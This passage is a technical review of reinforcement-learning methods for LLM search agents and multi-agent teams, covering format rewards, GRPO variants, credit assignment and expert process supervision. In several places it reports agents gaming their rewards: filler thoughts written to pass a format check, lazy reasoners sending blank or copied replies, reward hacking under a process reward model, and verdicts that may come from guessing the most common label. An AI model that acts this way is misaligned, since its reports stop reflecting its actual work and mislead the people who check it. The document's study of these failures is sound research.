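The queries usually matched the thoughts before them, but the thoughts used the retrieved evidence much less reliably. On HotpotQA, over 40% of Search-R1's thoughts failed the evidence check.

The Search-R1 agent in this table was trained with PPO, which can credit steps differently, so its scores may not apply to agents trained with GRPO. ReSearch used GRPO and was also weakest at using evidence. But its training questions and reward also differed from Search-R1's, so the table can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

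In one Search-R1 rollout, the agent had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The page it retrieved named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. The agent then wrote that there was no information about her husband and that it would try a different approach. It sent exactly the same query again and finally answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs. Wang and colleagues would count the repeated query as a duplicate search in their audit, but the agent's first mistake was misreading the page.

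The agent can also fail at the last step, by giving an answer that contradicts its reasoning. When asked which genre Wim Schuhmacher is associated with, it concluded in its last thought that the right genre was "parapsychology", but answered "reality television".

### How reliable the judges are

One of the paper's authors labelled 100 examples by hand to check the evidence scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with 87% of these labels. Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller, cheaper judge on labels from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it agreed with 91%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.739 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.819 for the smaller judge. This is substantial agreement, but with only one annotator, who was part of the research team.

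The judges' instructions are also looser than the definition, since judges check only whether the thought "considers" the retrieved information, not whether it draws a valid conclusion from it. A thought that misunderstands the page it discusses might therefore pass. An agent that finds useless pages and moves on without comment would probably fail, though it has done little harm. The evidence score is best read as a rough measure of how often the agent visibly responds to what it has found.

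Zhou and colleagues compared two judges of the link from thought to query, Claude and a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. On Natural Questions, the two gave the same label 94.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.058. The paper attributes the low kappa to nearly every query passing. That explains only part of it, because 94.7% agreement at these pass rates would normally give a kappa of about 0.5. Both judges passed more than nine in ten queries, so the high average is fairly secure, but it is doubtful that they agreed on which queries were bad.

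The check on the final answer, a text search, is the crudest. It works for short answers such as names, but it fails a thought that supports the answer in other words. It would be almost useless in a fact-checking team, because the word "false" can appear in a thought that gives no reason for the verdict. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 0.774 for the link between thought and answer with the text search, but only 0.461 with the model that detects implications. Zhou and colleagues preferred the text search because they found that this model often rejected coherent pairs when the answers were short.

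### The effect of a format reward

DeepSeek had rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, and Jin and colleagues tried adding such a reward to Search-R1. For the 7-billion-parameter models, a correct answer earned 1 if correctly formatted and 0.6 if not, while a wrong answer earned 0.4 if correctly formatted and 0 if not.

In their results, average exact match rose with the format reward in eight of twelve comparisons and fell in four, though they write that the reward consistently improved performance. It helped most with small base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and so have trouble calling the search engine correctly. Under PPO, the base model with 3 billion parameters improved from 30.3% to 38.9%. The base model with 7 billion parameters improved from 35.0% to 42.0% under GRPO, but only from 43.1% to 43.4% under PPO.

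Zhou and colleagues audited this last agent and found that its written steps had become much worse. Their figures, averaged over the seven test collections, come from their own evaluation, so exact match differs slightly from the original:

| Measure | No format reward | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| Thought to query | 0.846 | 0.764 |
| Evidence to thought | 0.608 | 0.363 |
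| Thought to answer | 0.808 | 0.150 |

The evidence scores in this table come from the smaller judge, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the HotpotQA score fell similarly, from 0.564 to 0.236.

The rollouts help explain the drop. After receiving the passages, the agent often wrote another sentence beginning "I need to find out" and searched again without discussing what it had found. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of searches and had to answer, so its last thought rarely contained the answer. This may be because the format check covers only the tags, so a stock sentence passes as easily as real reasoning.

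The agent's answers were still as accurate as before, with a slight improvement in exact match. The passages remain in the model's context, so it can take an answer from them without first writing anything about them. The low scores therefore show only that the agent's written thoughts stopped explaining how it used the evidence, and it may still have used it. Someone who relies on the transcript to check an answer would find most of the explanation missing.

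Format rewards don't always have this effect. ReSearch also rewarded correct formatting, but its agent used evidence in its thoughts about as often as the original Search-R1 agent did. It gave a wrong but well-formatted answer a reward of only 0.1, compared with 0.4 here. The smaller reward may have helped, although the two systems also differ in their algorithms and training questions.

### Changing only the shape of the reward

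Search-R1 and ReSearch differ in too many ways to show which outcome reward works better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards while keeping everything else the same: exact match, F1, and F1 with ReSearch's 0.1 for wrong but well-formatted answers. The researchers used GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, with five rollouts per question. They trained three agents with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested them on seven collections. The untrained model had an average exact match of 9.2%.

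| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| F1 with 0.1 for format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

These are the best results within the first 180 updates. All three rewards worked, but the agents trained on exact match came last with every seed, even though exact match was also the evaluation metric.

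The researchers attribute this to correct answers being too rare. Early in training, about 4.5% of rollouts were exact matches. If every rollout had that chance, 79% of groups of five would contain no match, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. The actual share is even higher because questions vary in difficulty. F1 still gives a partly right answer more reward than a completely wrong one. The researchers couldn't test this explanation directly because they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. However, the exact-match agents received the smallest updates on average with every seed, as the explanation predicts.

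Much of the difference came from rollouts that never reached an answer. On the four collections whose questions require several linked facts, 22.8% of the exact-match agents' rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% with F1 and 5.0% with F1 and the format reward. Among finished rollouts with two searches, the exact-match agents had the highest accuracy, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% and 34.1%. They may have had an advantage in that comparison, since they could have left more of the hard questions unfinished. Still, it suggests that their main weakness was failing to finish. Under exact match, a wrong answer and no answer both receive zero reward, so an agent that would otherwise answer wrongly has no incentive to finish.

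The format reward doesn't seem to have harmed the use of evidence here. With seed 42, it raised the share of rollouts with a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of answer words that also appeared in the retrieved passages rose from 83.0% to 88.5%. These figures cover the answers, not the thoughts, so they don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' result.

The format reward made training scores misleading. With seed 44, it produced the highest peak training reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training, 20.5%, because well-formatted wrong answers also received some reward. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence that answers are improving, unless the reward counts only correct answers.

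The ranking is not certain. Even if the three rewards were equally good, there would be a one in nine chance that one of them came last with all three seeds, and a one in 27 chance for a reward chosen in advance. The researchers also selected each agent's best version on the same questions they used to report its score. Exact match may also be slow to start, since its seed 44 agent improved from 24.9% to 31.8% when training continued to update 310.

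Results on larger models conflict. Song and colleagues compared F1 and exact-match rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy averaged 60.6% after F1 training and 39.7% after exact-match training, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. But nearly all of the difference came from two of the three test collections, and their exact-match reward also subtracted 1 for a wrong answer.

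*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found the opposite problem when it trained Search-R1 agents on F1. The agents increasingly gave no answer, which earned the same zero as a wrong one. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for not searching and 0.1 for not answering made training more stable. The small agents trained on plain F1 never developed this problem, and nobody yet knows what triggers it.

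These results may not carry over to fact checking. When the verdict is a single word, "true" or "false", F1 and exact match are the same reward, so partial credit isn't available. It is also less necessary, because if each verdict had an even chance of being right, only about 6% of groups of five would be all correct or all incorrect. The agents would have differences in reward to learn from at the start, but many would come from lucky guesses.

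## Training a team on one shared reward

A search agent working alone has to produce the right answer to earn its reward, but when a team shares one reward, an agent can contribute nothing and still receive full credit if a teammate answers correctly.

Several research groups adapted GRPO to teams in 2025 and 2026. Their systems differ in whether the agents share one set of weights (the model's trained parameters), which text each agent learns from, and whose rewards go into the average that GRPO subtracts. Most of the experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, on mathematics, programming, puzzles and questions with short answers. None of the experiments used true/false verdicts.

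### One model in several roles, or several models

If the agents of a fact-checking team share one model, each agent benefits from what the others learn, but an update that helps the search agent may harm the verdict agent. With separate models, each agent can specialise, but it learns only from its own attempts.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, compared giving each agent its own model with having the agents share one. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, one agent wrote code and the other wrote tests for it. With 1.7 billion parameters per model, separate models solved 24.0% of the problems and a shared model solved 20.9%. On the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, one agent reasoned in words and the other through code. There, with models of the same size, the shared model did better, with 39.6% against 35.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharing helps when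 the roles need similar skills. However, the OlympiadBench gap almost vanished with 8 billion parameters (56.8% against 56.6%).

Agents need to train together even when they are separate models. On Plan-Path, a grid route-finding task, two agents trained separately reached 11.0% and 14.5% accuracy alone and 16.0% as a team. Two agents trained as a team reached 96.0%. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of the two trained models, accuracy fell to 6.0%. The drop shows that the models had specialised, but not that both contributed to the result, since a model trained only on one role's instructions may fail when given any others.

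Separate models need not take much longer to train than one shared model. In *Dr. MAS*, the software kept only the active model in processor memory, so three separate 7-billion-parameter models could train on the same eight processors as one shared model, in about 26 hours instead of 25. Developers can also mix model sizes. A team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and two 3-billion-parameter agents did about as well as a team of three larger models, at an estimated 41.8% lower running cost.

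### Which text each agent learns from

Just as a search agent's update skips the retrieved text, an agent's update in a team should skip its teammates' messages.

In *MARS*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to train one model in two roles. A planner reasons about the question, sends searches and states the purpose of each one. A summariser then condenses the retrieved web pages for that purpose. Both roles receive the same reward, based on another language model's judgement of the final answer. The planner is trained only on its own reasoning and requests, and the summariser only on its summaries. Since one rollout can contain many summaries, the training program randomly drops or duplicates them until both roles have the same number of examples.

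Masking ensures that the update changes the right agent's text, but every summary in a rollout still receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped. So the researchers are only partly right that the summariser learns what makes one summary better than another.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many disciplines, training and tools together raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 3.52% to 7.38%. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 8.17%. The smaller system scored 5.47% without the summariser, when the planner read the raw pages itself. This comparison shows only that having a summariser helped. Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that the two roles improved by training together, but a better test of that would have been to freeze the summariser while training the planner.

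### Whose rewards to average

The simplest choice is to compare each rollout with the average for the whole team. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with the MAGRPO algorithm in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two separate 3-billion-parameter models wrote a program together, one writing a helper function and the other the main function, without seeing each other's work. Both received the same advantage, which was the team's reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation.

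The researchers tested the pair on problems they had selected or written because they divide well between two programmers. The pair passed 40.1% of the tests before training and 71.2% after, or 75.0% with a second attempt after error messages. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO passed 66.7%. The team's reward included credit for valid structure and syntax and a bonus when the main function used the helper properly, so it was not outcome-only.

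MAGRPO also trained pairs of agents to write summaries, raising their reward from 23.2% to 94.5% of the scale. But this reward measured only the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words, so a well-proportioned summary full of false statements could have scored just as highly.

A team average works less well when some agents act only in some rollouts. Suppose a fact-checking team attempts a claim eight times. In four rollouts it answers without searching and is right each time. In the other four it calls the search agent and is right once. The average reward is 0.625 across all rollouts but 0.25 across those with a search. With team-wide normalisation, the search agent gets an advantage of +0.77 for its one success and −1.29 for each of its three failures. Its average advantage is −0.77, so training makes most of what it wrote less likely, however good its queries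 were compared with one another.

*Dr. MAS* replaces the team's statistics with each agent's own:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the steps that agent k took. If an agent acts three times in a rollout, that rollout's reward counts three times. In the example, with one search per rollout, the search agent's success now has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58, so its advantages average to zero over all its steps. The agent that decides whether to search still gets its own signal about that decision.

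The main argument for this change concerns the size of the updates. With team-wide normalisation, the expected squared size of agent k's update is multiplied by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where μ and σ are the team's mean and standard deviation. This factor is 1.4 in the example, but it can become much larger when an agent's rewards differ sharply from the team's. Normalising per agent brings it back to 1.

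In one run with three separate 7-billion-parameter models, the search agent's updates under ordinary GRPO grew until the calculation broke down, and the team learned to stop calling that agent. Bypassing it may have been the right choice, since training had already damaged it. The team answered 28.0% of questions correctly, compared with 43.8% with per-agent normalisation. Using only each agent's own mean gave 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation gave 42.9%.

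The benefit was much smaller in the other three search settings, between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points. The 15.2% average gain that *Dr. MAS* reports for search is relative, and most of it comes from the run that failed. With 7 billion parameters, the best team scored only 1.7 points higher than a single agent trained with GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues go further and compare an agent's replies only with its other replies to the same context. Rollouts contain different messages by the second turn, so an ordinary group average compares an answer to a good question with an answer to a bad one. Their algorithm, AT-GRPO, samples four replies from the same point, scores them, and continues from the best. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 8-billion-parameter teams solved 96% to 98% of instances, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO. But the method requires a score for each reply as soon as the agent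 writes it, so the reward combines a team score with a score for the agent's own subtask. With only a final verdict, the program would have to finish many rollouts from every reply to produce these scores.

| System | Weights | Advantage relative to | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | Separate | The team's average | Shared, with credit for structure and cooperation |
| AT-GRPO | Shared or separate | The same agent's replies to the same context | Team score plus individual score |
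| MARS | Shared | The role's average | Shared, for the final answer |
| Dr. MAS | Shared or separate | The agent's average | Shared, for the final answer |

### The reasoner that stopped reasoning

Per-agent averages keep the updates at a sensible size, but every agent in a successful rollout still gets credit. The clearest evidence that this can leave an agent idle comes from ReMA, a system Wan and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each mathematics problem, a planner decides what to do next and a reasoner is supposed to do the calculations. Both are the same model under different instructions. They alternate until the planner ends the discussion and the reasoner gives the answer. One outcome reward then applies to every turn.

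Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's reasoner often returned a blank message, or copied or summarised the planner's. They call such a reasoner a lazy agent. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank message, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner repeated 2,520. The right answer is 1,260. The researchers' own system reached it after its planner asked which letters were repeated and its reasoner found both pairs.

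Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message in every layer and comparing its predictions of the next message with and without the block. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A blank message should score close to zero, and so should a copy of another message, because the model can still attend to the original.

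However, the measure covers only influence on the next message, not on the verdict. A reasoner that carefully checks a correct plan and replies "yes" may have little influence, while one that introduces a mistake may have a lot.

They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter team and also tested the team on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Team | MATH500 score | Reasoner's influence |
|---|---|---|
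| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Far below the planner's |
| ReMA with revised instructions | 75.6 | Higher, but below the untrained level |
| Dr. MAMR, the researchers' method | 78.4 | Rose steadily during training |

During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero as the planner's grew. The revised instructions banned blank and trivial replies and also told the planner not to calculate the final answer, so either change could have caused the small improvement.

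The scores themselves say little about whether laziness did any harm. The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems, and the standard error of a score near 75% on 500 problems is about 1.9 points. Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA is 20 problems, which is better evidence, though it comes from several changes at once. (The paper's main results table gives 78.6 instead of 78.4.)

Across seven mathematics tests, ReMA averaged 51.97%, slightly better than the untrained team's 50.24%. A team can therefore improve while one of its agents goes idle, and a developer who looked only at the average would think the training had worked. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.08%, so adding the second agent made the results worse. Dr. MAMR averaged 58.43%.

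### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of ReMA's training objective. It averages over the turns in a rollout, so that long discussions don't dominate the update. If a rollout has T turns and advantage A, each turn receives a push of A/T, ignoring clipping and the drift penalty. Suppose a reasoner's blank reply leads to a two-turn rollout and a real calculation leads to a six-turn one:

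| Final answer | Advantage | Push on each of two turns | Push on each of six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1/2 | +1/6 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1/2 | −1/6 |

When both rollouts succeed, training encourages the blank reply three times as strongly as the calculation, which is the proposed cause of laziness. In support, Zhang and colleagues observed that rollouts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others during the first 20 updates.

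They then say that the same bias holds for failed rollouts because the shorter one "is penalized less". Their own inequality implies the opposite. It states that the ratio of the two updates is

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{short}}\|}{\|g_{\text{long}}\|}=\frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

where κ is the size of the long rollout's update at that turn relative to the short one's, before the division. With two turns, six turns and κ = 1, the short rollout's update is three times as large. A larger update means more encouragement after a success but more discouragement after a failure. The division therefore favours short successes and long failures, the same pattern that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found for division by the number of tokens.

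This considerably weakens the explanation. If blank replies and calculations succeed equally often in every situation, and the reasoner can't distinguish promising situations from unpromising ones, the extra encouragement and discouragement cancel out on average.

They need not cancel if the reasoner can see how well things are going. Suppose the planner's first message is right half the time. The team then succeeds 90% of the time after a right message and 30% after a wrong one, whatever the reasoner replies. The overall success rate is 60%, so the average advantage is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.61 after a right message and −0.61 after a wrong one. Dividing by the number of turns gives:

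| Planner's message | Average push on a blank reply | Average push on a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Wrong | −0.31 | −0.10 |

The reasoner learns to output nothing when the planner seems to have solved the problem and to calculate when the planner seems to have failed. In practice, a calculation can also correct a wrong plan, which adds to the incentive to calculate after a failure. So the division may well encourage laziness, but mainly where the reasoner is least needed. A reasoner that misjudges the planner, as in the ELLIPSE example, would still output nothing when its help was needed.

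Removing the division would remove this preference. AT-GRPO's grouping would also remove it, because replies to the same message would have an average advantage of zero. But Dr. MAMR keeps the division by the number of tokens within each turn, so after a success a blank reply still gets far more credit per token than a long calculation.

A fall in the number of turns doesn't prove laziness either. In Zhao and colleagues' programming and mathematics teams, the discussion ended when the two agents agreed. The average number of turns fell during training, which they interpreted as closer cooperation. Laziness and closer cooperation are each plausible in the systems they were used to explain, but telling them apart would require measuring what each agent contributes.

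### Giving each agent its own credit

Dr. MAMR removes the division by the number of turns and adds two rewards for individual steps, so it is no longer outcome-only training. One reward measures how much a step influences the next message. The training program hides the step from the model and calculates how much the log-probability of the next message changes. It averages this change over steps with nearly the same meaning in other rollouts, so the score depends less on exact wording. The score then slightly adjusts the advantage, with a weight of 0.1.

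The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign, which matters to anyone implementing it. The paper defines the change as the log-probability without the step minus the log-probability with it. An influential step makes the next message more likely, so the change is negative. Adding it to the advantage as printed would penalise influence and encourage laziness. The reasoner's influence rose in the experiments, so the researchers' code probably reverses the sign.

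The other reward is for restarting. More active agents have longer discussions, and a reasoner can get stuck on its own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets the reasoner write a marker that discards its previous replies. To score the restart, the program hides those replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less likely. The reward is +1 if a right answer becomes more likely or a wrong answer becomes less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases. The untrained model rarely restarted, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate examples in which GPT-4o had inserted bad reasoning followed by a restart.

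Zhang and colleagues' showcase example is less convincing than their idea. The reasoner had to find where two parabolas meet a circle. It found all four points correctly, then restarted and listed the same four points. They present this as recovery from a mistake, but there was no mistake in the discarded work.

They also removed each part of the method in turn and retrained the 7-billion-parameter team:

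| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00% | 62.50% | 65.20% | 52.34% |
| With division by turns | 13.33% | 55.00% | 63.64% | 47.85% |
| Without influence credit | 13.33% | 52.50% | 63.38% | 45.31% |
| Without restarts | 16.67% | 57.50% | 63.90% | 50.58% |

All three parts seem to help, and influence credit seems to help most. The first two columns are weak evidence because AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so a fall from 20.00% to 13.33% on AIME is two problems. The researchers also didn't report the reasoner's influence in these versions, so the table doesn't show which parts cured laziness.

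Zhang and colleagues also tried a learned process reward model, which scored each turn for mathematical quality. Training collapsed after about 30 updates, which they attribute to reward hacking. They conclude that process rewards do not fix laziness.

The experiment shows only that one unusual way of adding a learned step reward failed, and leaves open whether a standard one would work. The paper's formula adds the step score to the probability ratio, not to the reward or the advantage. If a good turn scored 0.8, its ratio would start at 1.8 instead of 1, beyond the usual clipping limit of about 1.2. Training would then not reinforce the turn after a success, but would still penalize it fully after a failure. Training that mostly penalizes could collapse without any reward hacking. Laziness was also not measured in this run.

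*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a more direct way to assign credit, in a system called SHARP. A planner gives subtasks to workers, which are all the same model. After a rollout, the program hides one worker's contribution and scores the result again:

$$c_m=r(\text{full rollout})-r(\text{rollout without worker }m)$$

SHARP assigns each worker credit by checking how the answer changes when that worker is hidden. The credit is +1 if a right answer becomes wrong, −1 if a wrong answer becomes right, and 0 if nothing changes. The planner receives a share of its workers' average positive credit. SHARP adds these amounts to the shared outcome reward and to a reward for valid tool calls, then normalises per agent.

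SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every subset of its teammates. SHARP only removes one worker from the complete team, which takes less computation but gives different results when workers overlap. Suppose two search agents each find a page about the Chrysler Building, and either page is enough for the right verdict. Removing either agent changes nothing, so both receive zero, whereas their Shapley values would be one half each. A fact-checking team that wants independent confirmation would therefore need something closer to the full calculation.

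True/false verdicts also make it harder to credit the search agent correctly. If the program hides an essential report and the verdict agent guesses because it has no evidence, the guess will still be right half the time, and the search agent will then get no credit for the report. The program would have to repeat the comparison several times to estimate the report's value.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56% on four question-answering tests, compared with 30.81% for the best team trained without individual credit. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% when no agent received individual credit, 47.60% when only the planner did, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% when both did.

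Training had a modest effect on the workers themselves. The share with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. More than 80% still made no measurable difference. Not all of them were idle, since a worker also receives zero credit when a teammate duplicates its work or when the team would have failed anyway.

### Idle agents without training

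An agent may contribute little partly because of how the model behaved before training, and not only because the reward is shared. Zhang and colleagues found blank and copied replies within the first 20 updates, which suggests that the model already produced some of them before training. GRPO can make a behavior more common only if it appears in the sampled rollouts. But ReMA's untrained agents influenced each other more evenly than its trained ones, so training made an existing tendency worse.

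ReMA's original instructions probably contributed too. They told the planner to break the solution into steps and confirm the answer, but did not tell it to leave the calculation to the reasoner. A planner that solved the whole problem was therefore following its instructions, even though this left the reasoner with nothing to do.

Liu and colleagues' programming pairs also cooperated poorly before training. Even when the agent writing the main function could see the helper function, the pair earned only 35.1% of the available cooperation score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The score understates how often the agent used the helper, because cooperation counted only if the program met the earlier requirements. After training without communication between the agents, the score was 83.4%. This shows that training can make a team less idle, but not that an outcome reward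 alone would have the same effect, because the reward included a bonus for cooperation.

Some tasks don't need two agents. HumanEval includes problems as small as finding the length of a string. Liu and colleagues found that such problems pushed their agents towards programs in which the helper did everything and the main function only called it, so they built the set of problems that divide well. A fact-checking team faces the same issue with claims that the verdict agent can settle from memory. It may be efficient for the search agent to stay idle on those claims, but a reward for influence would encourage it to send unnecessary messages.

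## Checking steps against expert annotations

Two studies from 2026, one in clinical genetics and one in fact checking, compared agents' steps with experts' records of the evidence they had relied on in the same cases. These records are a firmer standard than a language model's judgment, which can be mistaken, or a measure of influence, which doesn't show whether a message was right. Both studies trained agents with GRPO on the verdict alone, and then again on the verdict and the steps together. Rewarding the steps brought them much closer to the experts' in both studies, but clearly improved the verdicts only in fact checking.

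### A supervisor and six specialists

In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge how well the scientific literature supports the claim that a gene causes a disease. The reference classifications came from the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), whose expert panels read the literature and classify each gene–disease pair as Definitive, Strong, Moderate, Limited or No Known Disease Relationship. The panels use genetic evidence from patients and families, and experimental evidence from biochemistry, cells and animals. Lee and colleagues used only the experimental evidence.

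A supervisor agent reads the abstracts of articles about a pair and decides which of six specialist agents should read which article in full. The specialists cover biochemical function, protein interaction, gene expression, functional alteration, model systems (such as zebrafish with the gene disabled) and rescue (experiments in which restoring the gene removes the symptoms). Each specialist reports whether the article contains evidence of its kind and, if so, which subtype. The supervisor makes all its calls to the specialists at once, then reads their reports and classifies the pair.

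The researchers had 931 pairs for training and 220 for testing, and the test pairs came from expert panels that had not contributed to the training set. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained only the supervisor; the specialists were untrained copies of the same model. To save computing time, they didn't run the specialists during training, and instead gave the supervisor the experts' own annotation for each call, with the correct subtype and a clinician's summary. The "outcome-only" supervisor therefore saw expert annotations too, although its reward didn't depend on them.

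### The two rewards

The outcome reward depends on how far the verdict is from the experts' label. The five labels have ranks from 0 (No Known Disease Relationship) to 4 (Definitive), and the reward for a verdict y when the correct label is y* is

$$R_{\text{out}}=4\,\big(1-0.5\,|\operatorname{rank}(y)-\operatorname{rank}(y^*)|\big)$$

An exact match earns 4, a verdict one level off earns 2, and confusing the two extremes earns −4.

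The process reward compares the supervisor's set of calls, C, with the set that the annotations imply, C*. A call matches only if both the specialist and the article are right. The score s is the F1 of the two sets, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share nothing:

$$s=\frac{2\,|C\cap C^*|}{|C|+|C^*|}\qquad R_{\text{proc}}=8s^3-4$$

Each malformed call subtracts another 0.5, and the reward can't go below −4. Cubing the score s gives partial matches very little reward. Suppose the experts found two kinds of evidence in an article. A supervisor that makes exactly those two calls gets a reward of 4. If it adds one unnecessary call, s is 0.8 and the reward is only 0.10. If it makes just one of the two calls, s is 0.67 and the reward is −1.63.

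The combined reward is the average of the two. (The printed formula also multiplies this average by 4, which would contradict the stated range of −4 to 4, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes such a factor anyway.)

### Better verdicts without better evidence

Lee and colleagues compared the evidence each team found with the evidence the experts had recorded. Evidence F1 measures the overlap between the two sets of subtypes, averaged over the test cases. Evidence accuracy counts only the cases where the sets are identical.

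| Supervisor | Training | Verdict accuracy | Call F1 | Evidence accuracy | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 0.314 | 0.467 | 0.014 | 0.353 |
| 1.7 billion | Verdict only | 0.786 | 0.383 | 0.109 | 0.184 |
| 1.7 billion | Verdict and calls | 0.750 | 0.485 | 0.291 | 0.501 |
| 4 billion | None | 0.195 | 0.504 | 0.068 | 0.417 |
| 4 billion | Verdict only | 0.732 | 0.479 | 0.045 | 0.392 |
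| 4 billion | Verdict and calls | 0.732 | 0.588 | 0.291 | 0.520 |
| 8 billion | None | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.095 | 0.469 |
| 8 billion | Verdict only | 0.705 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.396 |
| 8 billion | Verdict and calls | 0.718 | 0.611 | 0.327 | 0.542 |

The smallest team shows the pattern most clearly. Verdict-only training more than doubled its accuracy while its evidence F1 fell by almost half.

Verdict-only training lowered evidence F1 in all six of Lee and colleagues' comparisons but raised evidence accuracy in four, so their claim that it consistently made every measure of the steps worse is too strong. The comparisons cover both teams and single agents that did the whole task without specialists. In the smallest team, evidence accuracy rose from 3 cases out of 220 to 24. Perhaps the trained supervisor triggered fewer false reports of evidence, which would produce more exact matches, but also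 missed more of the real evidence, which would lower F1.

Some of the declines are also tiny. One test case changes the rate by 0.0045, so the 8-billion-parameter supervisor's drop in perfectly chosen calls, from 0.132 to 0.127, amounts to one case. The evidence clearly got worse only in the smallest team. For the larger two, it is safer to conclude that verdict accuracy more than tripled without any improvement in the evidence.

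The combined reward's benefit for the steps is much clearer. Across the six comparisons, systems trained with both rewards found exactly the same evidence as the experts in 64 to 84 cases, compared with 10 to 26 for systems rewarded only for the verdict.

The combined reward made almost no difference to verdict accuracy. Lee and colleagues note that it gave higher accuracy in four of six comparisons, but in two of those four the difference was a single case. Across all six comparisons, the systems trained with both rewards got four more verdicts right out of 1,320. With 220 cases, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 2.9 percentage points.

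The abstract gives a more favourable picture because it combines scores from two versions of the 4-billion-parameter team trained with both rewards. It reports an accuracy of 0.750 and an evidence F1 of 0.520. In the main results, the version with an F1 of 0.520 has an accuracy of 0.732, the same as the verdict-only team. The version with an accuracy of 0.750, whose specialists the researchers also fine-tuned, has an F1 of 0.512.

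### Always answering "Definitive"

The smallest verdict-only team got 173 verdicts right but found exactly the experts' evidence in only 24 cases, so at least 149 of its correct verdicts came with incomplete or wrong evidence. A team could get this result by always guessing the same label, if that label were common enough.

Lee and colleagues don't give the distribution of labels in their test set, but one ClinGen panel's classifications offer a rough substitute. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* lists 111 classifications from the panel's first four years, of which 78 were Definitive, 9 Strong, 15 Moderate and 9 Limited. Always answering "Definitive" on these would be right 70.3% of the time. The twelve systems that Lee and colleagues trained were right 70.5% to 79.5% of the time.

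The mix of labels may differ between panels, and "Definitive" could be even more common in Lee and colleagues' test set, because they kept only pairs with experimental evidence in open-access articles, and well-established pairs probably have more such articles. The trained systems may therefore be little or no better than always giving the same answer. Calculating accuracy separately for each label and averaging the results would help show whether they are better, because always giving the same answer scores only 25% on that measure when there are four labels.

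The results for untrained models also suggest that the trained model was guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, was right only 20.9% of the time without training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned from 931 examples to weigh genetic research better than DeepSeek-V3.2, but it could easily have learned how often ClinGen uses each label.

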